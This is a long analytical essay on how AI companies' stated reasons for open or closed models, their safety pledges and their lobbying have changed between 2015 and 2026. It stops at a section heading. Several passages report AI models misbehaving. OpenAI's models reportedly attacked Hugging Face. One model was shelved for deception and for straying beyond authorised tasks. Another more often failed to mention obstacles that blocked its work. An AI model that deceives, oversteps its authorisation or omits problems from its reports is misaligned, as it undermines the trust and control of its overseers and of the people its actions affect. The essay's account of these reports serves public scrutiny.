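On July 23, 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". It accompanied Llama 3.1, Meta's most capable model at the time, whose weights anyone could download. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* collects the main arguments. Zuckerberg thought open models should be safer because more people could examine them. He proposed judging a model's danger by whether it made more harm possible than a quick Google search would. According to TIME, safety critics answered that open models had already produced deepfakes and could lead to much worse.

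He also gave a business reason. Selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", he wrote, so giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as giving models away would undercut its rivals' revenue. This unusually frank remark gave readers reason to expect the policy to change when Meta wanted to sell access.

Meta used openness to justify two requests in 2024. It told California's legislators that SB 1047 would discourage the release of open models by holding developers responsible for what other people did with them. In September, Zuckerberg and other executives signed an open letter asking European regulators for quick, uniform decisions that would let companies train on Europeans' data. They warned that Europe would otherwise miss out on open models.

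On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) described this as at odds with the letter of the year before. By the strict test used here, it isn't quite a reversal, because Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. But in 2024 he offered safety as a reason to release models, and in 2025 he offered it as a reason to hold them back.

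The timing does not help Meta's explanation. Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, and Reuters says this forced the change in strategy. Meta then hired an expensive new research team and began to favour models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Jewish World Review. The safety concern predated this commercial need, but Meta acted on it only after the need arose. On July 18, twelve days before Zuckerberg wrote about being rigorous, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice, which has a chapter on the safety of the most capable models. Meta had legal objections to the code, so its refusal doesn't prove indifference to safety, but it did pass up an obvious chance to commit to the caution it was about to announce.

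A year later, Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness, first in The Wall Street Journal in late July 2026 and then at length in an August 10 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. In the essay, he rejected as "inherently problematic" the idea that people can be safe from AI only if a powerful few control it. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

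Meta kept that promise. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights on October 15, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model under a new name. The model had been Meta's best when Zuckerberg made the promise, but it was the second best by the time anyone could download it, because three days earlier Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without opening its weights. Meta acknowledged the gap between the two models, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

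Zuckerberg's main new reason for opening up in 2026 was competition from Chinese open-weight models. These were already a serious challenge when he turned cautious in July 2025, so the same reason applied then. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model that January and alarmed American investors within days.

Meta can reasonably reply that one more open model adds less risk once people can download a dangerous capability from somebody else. Chinese open models had improved a great deal by August 2026, when Reuters described them as rivalling the top American systems. This argument repeats the 2024 comparison with Google, with a stronger competitor in Google's place, so Zuckerberg's reasoning on this point has been fairly consistent. He also announced that independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, review whether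 releases met them. Meta had announced no such oversight with Llama.

The commercial explanation fits the same dates at least as well. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind loses little by giving away what few people would pay for, and gains developers who build on its technology. Muse Wonder is hard to reconcile with the principled explanation, since Meta kept for itself the one model it had most to lose by sharing. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) sensibly accepted Zuckerberg's argument for spreading AI widely while refusing to rely on him to do it.

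In the August essay, Zuckerberg asked for fewer restrictions on training data, easier construction of data centres, and no limits on foreign open models. He also defended distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quotes him as wanting to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". But until July 2024, Meta's own Llama licence forbade people to use the models' outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, so by 2026 it was asking for something it had already granted to others.

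### OpenAI: from sharing research to selling access

When OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. This promise covered research and left open whether the company would release every model. It was also weaker than people remember, since an employer can encourage publication and still forbid it in a particular case.

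In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI promised openness, Sutskever wrote in an email that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. OpenAI published the email in 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit. It had told the public something similar in its April 2018 charter, which said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

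The company first acted on that warning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2 holds up better than any other reason either company has given for closing a model. OpenAI named the kind of harm it was looking for and released the model when it did not find it. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt, and OpenAI did create a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after announcing it, but the company had stated its concern almost a year before that arm existed.

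When OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, customers could send text to the model over the internet and pay for the answers, but they could not download it. The first reason OpenAI listed for this was that selling the technology would help pay for its research, and the third was preventing misuse. The company still published a long paper on how it had built GPT-3, so it remained open in the first sense but no longer in the third.

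In March 2023 OpenAI gave up most of the first promise as well. The GPT-4 Technical Report left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also acknowledged the reversal, saying that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

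OpenAI began a partial return to openness in January 2025. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. On August 5, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and presented them partly as a way to have the world build on American technology. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model, without open weights. Meta did much the same in October 2026, but released its closed model first.

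OpenAI tested its claim that gpt-oss was safe to release. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. They also found that it added little to what existing open models could do. OpenAI was judging its own work, but its reasoning was specific enough for outsiders to challenge, and they could use the released weights to test it.

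### The 2026 open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and groups published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. They asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked officials not to confuse distillation with theft. The letter does not mention China, but it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out.

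The letter shows how easily an argument can switch between meanings of "open". Its signatories first credit the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose code anyone could study, with showing that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They then claim the same benefit for open weights. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, objected that nobody can read a model's billions of weights line by line as they would read code. On his reading, the signatories had quietly replaced "safe because people can understand it" with "safe because people can test it".

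He is right about the analogy, but testing still has some value, because researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that the owners of closed models rarely allow. A recent example also supported the claim that defenders need open-weight models. According to Reuters, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

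OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing from the first list of signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that these companies had the most to gain from a crackdown. That explanation became less convincing once OpenAI and Google signed. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories the next day, and Google was on the list by August 3, when it had passed 270 names. Signing did not oblige the companies to do anything. Perhaps neither feared open models as much as outsiders assumed, or perhaps neither wanted to be seen holding out after so many of its customers had signed.

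Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published a response in which Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

OpenAI's signature is in tension with two of its other positions. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, the company proposed that the US and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. It can still hold that view, since the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and does not specify which those are. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, yet the letter defends distillation. The letter makes an exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" but does not explain whether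 breaking a company's terms would count. OpenAI and Zuckerberg, who wants to learn from anything he can observe, could therefore both sign.

In September, Lehane cited the letter when he set out OpenAI's plan for a national safety law. He wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models competed on cost and control rather than at the frontier. In the same post, he warned that open models would increasingly approach today's frontier, and gave this as a reason for Congress to act quickly.

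Both statements can be true, but they leave a gap in the law he proposed. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. A law that applies above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover those open models within the year. If the law instead applies to the few laboratories that are furthest ahead, an open model could acquire the same dangerous ability a few months later and not be covered. Lehane asked for rules that were both "capability-based" and confined to a "handful" of laboratories, and Congress would eventually have to choose between the two.

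### Did the reasons come before the commercial need?

| Decision | Main reason given | When the company first gave it | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, February 2019 | Misuse | April 2018 or earlier | For-profit arm created in March 2019 |
| OpenAI withholds details of GPT-4, March 2023 | Competition, then safety | Competition in 2023, safety in 2018 | Paying customers since 2020 |
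| OpenAI releases gpt-oss, August 2025 | An American base for others to build on | Early 2025 | DeepSeek's success in January 2025 |
| Meta becomes "careful", July 2025 | New safety risks | April 2024 | Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025 |
| Meta opens models again, August 2026 | Concentrated power, Chinese rivals | July 2024 for concentrated power | Models behind those of its rivals |

Most of these reasons were on record before the commercial pressure listed in the last column, so the companies did not simply invent them when they became useful. But a company that has said both that openness is good and that some models are too dangerous to release can cite whichever suits it. GPT-2 differs from the other cases because OpenAI acted on its reason before it had much to sell, and changed course when the evidence came in.

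### Which requests outlived the promise?

Companies have mostly asked for open models to be left alone after releasing such models themselves. Meta did so in 2024, when Llama was its flagship. In 2023 Altman suggested lighter rules for open-source projects while asking for licences for frontier models, so OpenAI was never plainly hostile to the idea, but it began to advocate for it only in 2026, after releasing gpt-oss. The request appears to be succeeding. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that in August 2026 the administration told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

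OpenAI, however, kept asking for freedom to train on other people's published work after it had stopped publishing most of its own. It made the case as early as late 2019, well before Altman's written answers to the Senate in 2023, when the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for views on AI and intellectual property. OpenAI replied that training was fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and asked for an authoritative ruling. It had just released the full version of GPT-2. It made the same argument to the British Parliament after GPT-4, when it no longer disclosed what its models were trained on, and to the White House in 2025.

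Meta's record is similar. It wanted access to European data in 2024, asked the White House in March 2025 to declare that training on publicly available data was fair use, and asked again for fewer limits on data in August 2026. In between, it stopped releasing its best models openly. Zuckerberg now defends the request as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but looser data rules would help Muse Wonder just as much as Muse Spark Open.

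There may be good arguments for letting companies train on copyrighted work whether or not the resulting model is open. But a company that justifies such training by saying its models will be open could agree to make that a legal requirement. For example, Congress might permit the training only if the developer releases the model's weights within a year. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has proposed anything like that.

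## Have companies kept their own safety commitments?

AI companies have kept their safety commitments unevenly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made a set of promises to the White House, and by the end of 2024 the average company had published evidence of keeping about half of them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a much weaker one, before its models reached the capability levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep.

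A promise about a company's own conduct is a better test of its principles than its position on a bill, because outsiders can later compare the promise with what the company did. They learn more when the promise is specific. Suppose a company promises to test every model for six weeks. If it tests one for only six days, it has broken the promise. If it announces that from next year it will test for only four weeks, it has revised the promise openly, and anyone who relied on it can object. But if the company had only promised to "take testing seriously", it could claim that six days was enough.

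### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each of the 16 companies kept its commitments.

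The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House document. A company earned a point if material it had published by December 31, 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
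|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was 53%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. Results varied more between commitments than between most companies.

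| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% |
| Using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

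The paper's table of indicators gives Palantir all three points for protecting model weights, but its text gives the company none. The abstract's 17% average for that commitment uses the score of zero. With either score, this commitment had the least evidence behind it.

The 92% score for marking AI-made content is too high because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

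### What a low score means

A missing point doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, since details of its defences might help a thief. This explanation is less convincing for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, since a company that pays them has every reason to advertise them. Eight of the 16 companies still scored zero on that commitment.

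The scores can also overstate the commitments' effect. Every company earned a point for reporting what its models could do, which also helps to market them. The study could not show which practices the companies would have adopted without the commitments, so OpenAI's 83% may partly reflect what it would have published anyway.

The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. If each awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would have agreed on half the decisions by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.5. The one-point difference between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore means very little, but the gap between either of them and Apple is too large to be explained by disagreement between the scorers.

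In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. The two findings aren't fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects.

Part of the trouble was that some promises were almost impossible to break, because a company could keep them by doing very little. In one, companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. Wang and colleagues thought that encryption on Meta's platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they still gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations.

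The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that signed it but never built such a model had arguably promised very little. The researchers recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

### A precise promise that Anthropic broke

Anthropic (2023) made much more specific promises in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities.

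To notice when a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic promised to test it every time its "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much to reach that level.

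In October 2024, Anthropic reported several failures to follow its policy exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin that made it safe to keep training between tests, and had relied on rough predictions instead.

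Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case. Outsiders have to take its word for that, but they know about the failures only because Anthropic disclosed them, which counts in its favour. It responded by extending the limit between tests from three months to six and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It said that nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence. That may well be true, but the new wording also made it harder to tell when the company had broken its commitment.

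Anthropic did keep a more demanding promise. In May 2025 it applied the third level of safeguards to its most capable models, including software that blocks answers that could help someone make biological weapons. It says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model was capable enough to require them.

### The promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not provide the required safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies and called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own.

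The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it describes its own safety goals as "not hard commitments".

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards fall behind | If a rival lacks safeguards |
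|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause development or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Pause training of equally or more capable models until security is adequate | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| February 2026 | Disclose the gap, and delay only in two situations | No duty to delay |

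The two situations concern models that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay until its safeguards match its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic can proceed if a careless competitor is close behind.

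Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since it must delay only when the evidence is clear or strong, it will usually be free to continue when it knows little about its rivals.

Anthropic did add some duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review any report that covers a model of this kind and leaves out important information. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. But any company can do that, and the original promise was valuable because it could require Anthropic to pause.

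### Were Anthropic's reasons good enough?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models came out before the trials ended. This is a good reason to redesign the thresholds, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's safeguards should depend on its competitors'.

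The second was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US government had turned to competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Under the old policy, though, Anthropic was to pause if it could not meet a requirement. The difficulty justifies continuing only if a pause by Anthropic alone would do no good.

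Anthropic's real argument is about competition. It wrote that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it wrote that the dangers of other companies' language models would not make the same dangers acceptable in its own. It said then that the reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom." The 2026 policy uses the same phrase to explain why its commitments depend on what competitors do.

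The change also began earlier than Anthropic's account suggests. In 2026 the company wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did. But a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The 2026 rewrite made that exception the normal rule.

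Other companies had similar clauses. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A single reckless developer could therefore give all three companies grounds to relax their protections at the same time.

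According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its rewrite of the policy as a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Thezvi asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic probably did not break its promise to pause, since it announced and explained the change before reaching the higher levels. But the public had no advance notice, because the new policy took effect the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, one of the policy's thresholds. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, but the next one would have required protection against theft by states. Anthropic therefore removed the promise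 as it approached the time when stopping would be expensive, which is when the promise mattered most.

### The release that OpenAI called off

The strongest recent evidence that safety standards can change a company's conduct comes from OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

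Shelving a major model costs a company sales and gives its rivals time to catch up, so the decision was more than a statement of good intentions. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only two months before. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to wait. We would learn more if a company held back a model that its customers would love but that endangered other people.

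OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company reported that on most of its alignment tests, the model scored about the same as its predecessor. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI's standard may therefore have prevented the release of a worse-behaved model but not required a much better one.

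### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic launched a share sale that raised more than $81 billion, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for self-serving regulation.

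Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the nonprofit led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre had said only that it had "joined" the coalition.

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. They disagree about what should happen instead. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, whereas Guillaume Verdon belongs to the movement that wants to speed AI up, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Some also have commercial interests in the field. Thomas Wolf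 co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and now runs another AI company.

Anthropic made an earlier change to its safety policy more quietly than the February 2026 rewrite, which it explained at length in public. In 2023, it had promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before it trained any model that had reached the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025, less than two months before it first applied the third level's safeguards. The changelog at the back of the policy recorded this, but the summary on Anthropic's website described the update as minor and mentioned only the looser commitment that replaced the promise.

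If one of the models concerned had already reached the third level in training by then, Anthropic had broken the promise before withdrawing it. The public documents do not show whether one had. In its 2026 explanation, Anthropic wrote that it had "hoped" to define the later levels in more detail, although the 2023 policy used the word "commit".

In its February post, Anthropic's main defence on the pledges was that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It is better for a company to admit that it won't keep a promise than to make the promise meaningless. In his December reply, Amodei defended the company's lobbying record, except for the preemption clause in the leaked draft.

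The accusation of racing is harder to settle from documents. Anthropic's defence depends on its own prediction that others would carry on less carefully if it stopped, and Anthropic benefits from that prediction.

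## Why would a company change its position but not its request?

AI companies' arguments have changed more with the government in power than with new evidence about AI. Commercial interest best explains why some requests stayed the same while the arguments around them changed. The reasons for changes in 2026 are the hardest to identify, because alarming new models and sudden government restrictions arrived within weeks of each other, and either could have changed a company's position.

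One company's motives are hard to establish, but comparing it with its rivals helps. Tern, the invented AI company, could have many reasons for giving up on licences in October. If its four largest competitors also give up on them that month, the cause is probably something that happened to all five companies.

### Six explanations and what they predict

Companies usually explain a change of position by saying they have learned something. If that is true, the position should change soon after the evidence appears, regardless of who is in office, and rivals who have seen the same evidence should change their positions in the same direction. The request should normally change too, because a company that has changed its mind about a danger has little reason to want exactly the same law.

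A company may instead be adapting to the people in power. Its position then changes after an election or a change of policy, and its rivals' positions change at the same time, even if the companies started from different beliefs. The company keeps making the same request in new words, unless the new officials dislike the request itself.

A company that is bargaining asks for the strongest rule it thinks can pass, so its request should shrink when a bill is in trouble and grow when the votes improve. It also has a reason to keep its first preference on record, because it hopes to return to that preference later. Amodei explained Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 this way.

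In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The benefits can include subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, or fixed prices. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where railways had more to lose from road haulage. Capture theory predicts that large AI companies will favour rules that their smaller rivals struggle to meet, and will keep asking for them under whatever justification works.

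Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added to Stigler's account in 1983. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for the day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Yandle's account doesn't require anyone to lie, so it fits companies full of people who sincerely fear AI better than Stigler's does. It predicts that one request will attract supporters with different reasons, so that when one reason stops being persuasive, another is available.

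The last explanation is that a company doesn't have a single view. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the official policies outsiders expect but keep them separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. At an AI company, safety staff write risk reports for researchers while policy staff write to the White House. If decoupling is the explanation, we would expect the company to make contradictory statements in the same month, and its policy staff to sound more like their counterparts at rival companies than like their own safety colleagues.

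| Explanation | When the position changes | What rivals do | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After new evidence | Move the same way if they have the same evidence | Changes with the position |
| Adaptation | After an election or a change of policy | Move together | Stays, with a new justification |
| Bargaining | When a bill's chances change | Differ, depending on what each wants | Gets stronger or weaker |
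| Capture | When the old argument stops working | Large companies agree and small ones object | Keeps favouring large companies |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | When a more useful moral argument appears | Join the same coalition for different reasons | Stays, with several justifications |
| Decoupling | No real change, because different staff are speaking | Policy staff sound alike | Depends on who is asking |

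### Five submissions in March 2025

The best natural experiment began with the November 2024 presidential election. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and asked the public to help write an AI Action Plan. The consultation's wording made clear what kind of answer he wanted. According to NITRD, the federal research programme that collected the comments, the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

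OpenAI, Anthropic (2025) and Google published their submissions, Google's under the title *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Microsoft's and Meta's requests are known mainly from press summaries, including those by Axios (2025) and PYMNTS, in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. One subject of dispute was the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced American chips most of them could buy. The comparison of the companies' views on the rule comes largely from journalist David Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025).

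| Company | State laws | Federal role in frontier AI | Chips and exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override them for companies that join a federal scheme | Voluntary testing | Put more countries in the top tier |
| Google | Override them for frontier models | Rules for particular uses of AI, built on existing law | The diffusion rule burdens American cloud companies |
| Anthropic | No request | Build up government testing, and require it if the evidence shows critical risks | Tighten controls, including on Nvidia's H20 chip |
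| Microsoft | No request in the summaries | Support the federal standards agency | Put more countries in the top tier and enforce security rules for data centres |
| Meta | Fragmented state rules raise costs | Do not restrict open models | No export controls on open models |

All five companies wrote in the same few weeks because they had the same deadline, so we can't infer anything from the timing. The vocabulary they shared is more revealing. Google complained that AI policy had long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and Anthropic, which had built its reputation on warning about those risks, wrote of maintaining America's "dominance".

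Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, reported that Meta never used the word "safety" and that OpenAI and Google each used it once. OpenAI's document contains the word at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about international standards. That is still few for a company whose website had mentioned safety 687 times the year before.

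The companies may have learned something that winter that changed their positions. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the companies were responding to the Chinese model or to the new president. The content of the submissions is more helpful. R1 showed that Chinese developers were close behind, but not that frontier models had become safer or that state laws were slowing American companies down. OpenAI wrote that the model was "at best on par with several US models".

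Anthropic tested R1, found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly. OpenAI took R1 as a sign that America's lead was narrowing and that state laws would help China. Learning can't easily explain why the two companies drew such different lessons from R1, each matching what it already wanted. Platformer made the same point about OpenAI and Meta, which used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before most people had heard of DeepSeek.

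OpenAI's request had changed less than its talk of 781 state bills suggests. That figure comes from the introduction to its proposal, but the clause that sets out the legal protection covers only state rules on "frontier model security", with SB 1047 as the example. OpenAI had objected to the same kind of law in August 2024, before the election, and asked Congress to override such laws in June 2026. Over those two years, it changed its justification and what it offered in return but kept the core of the request.

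Companies with no reputation for worrying about superintelligence asked for preemption too. IBM, Uber and JPMorgan Chase wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and the lobbying group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Any business that operates in many states would rather follow one set of rules, so we can explain OpenAI's and Google's request without assuming anything about their beliefs about AI.

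A purely commercial explanation fits Anthropic poorly. It faced the same government and would also have saved money under a single set of rules, but it did not ask for preemption. It adapted its language and kept its main requests. It even wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, as a company might when bargaining, to keep a stronger rule on record. In July 2025, after the White House had published its plan, Anthropic welcomed much of it but still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards.

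That doesn't mean Anthropic's requests are free of self-interest. Anthropic sells no chips, and its Chinese competitors need them, so tighter export controls would hurt it little and could help it a good deal. As Yandle's theory would predict, officials who fear China's military can support the same control as an American company that competes with Chinese laboratories.

### China as the common justification

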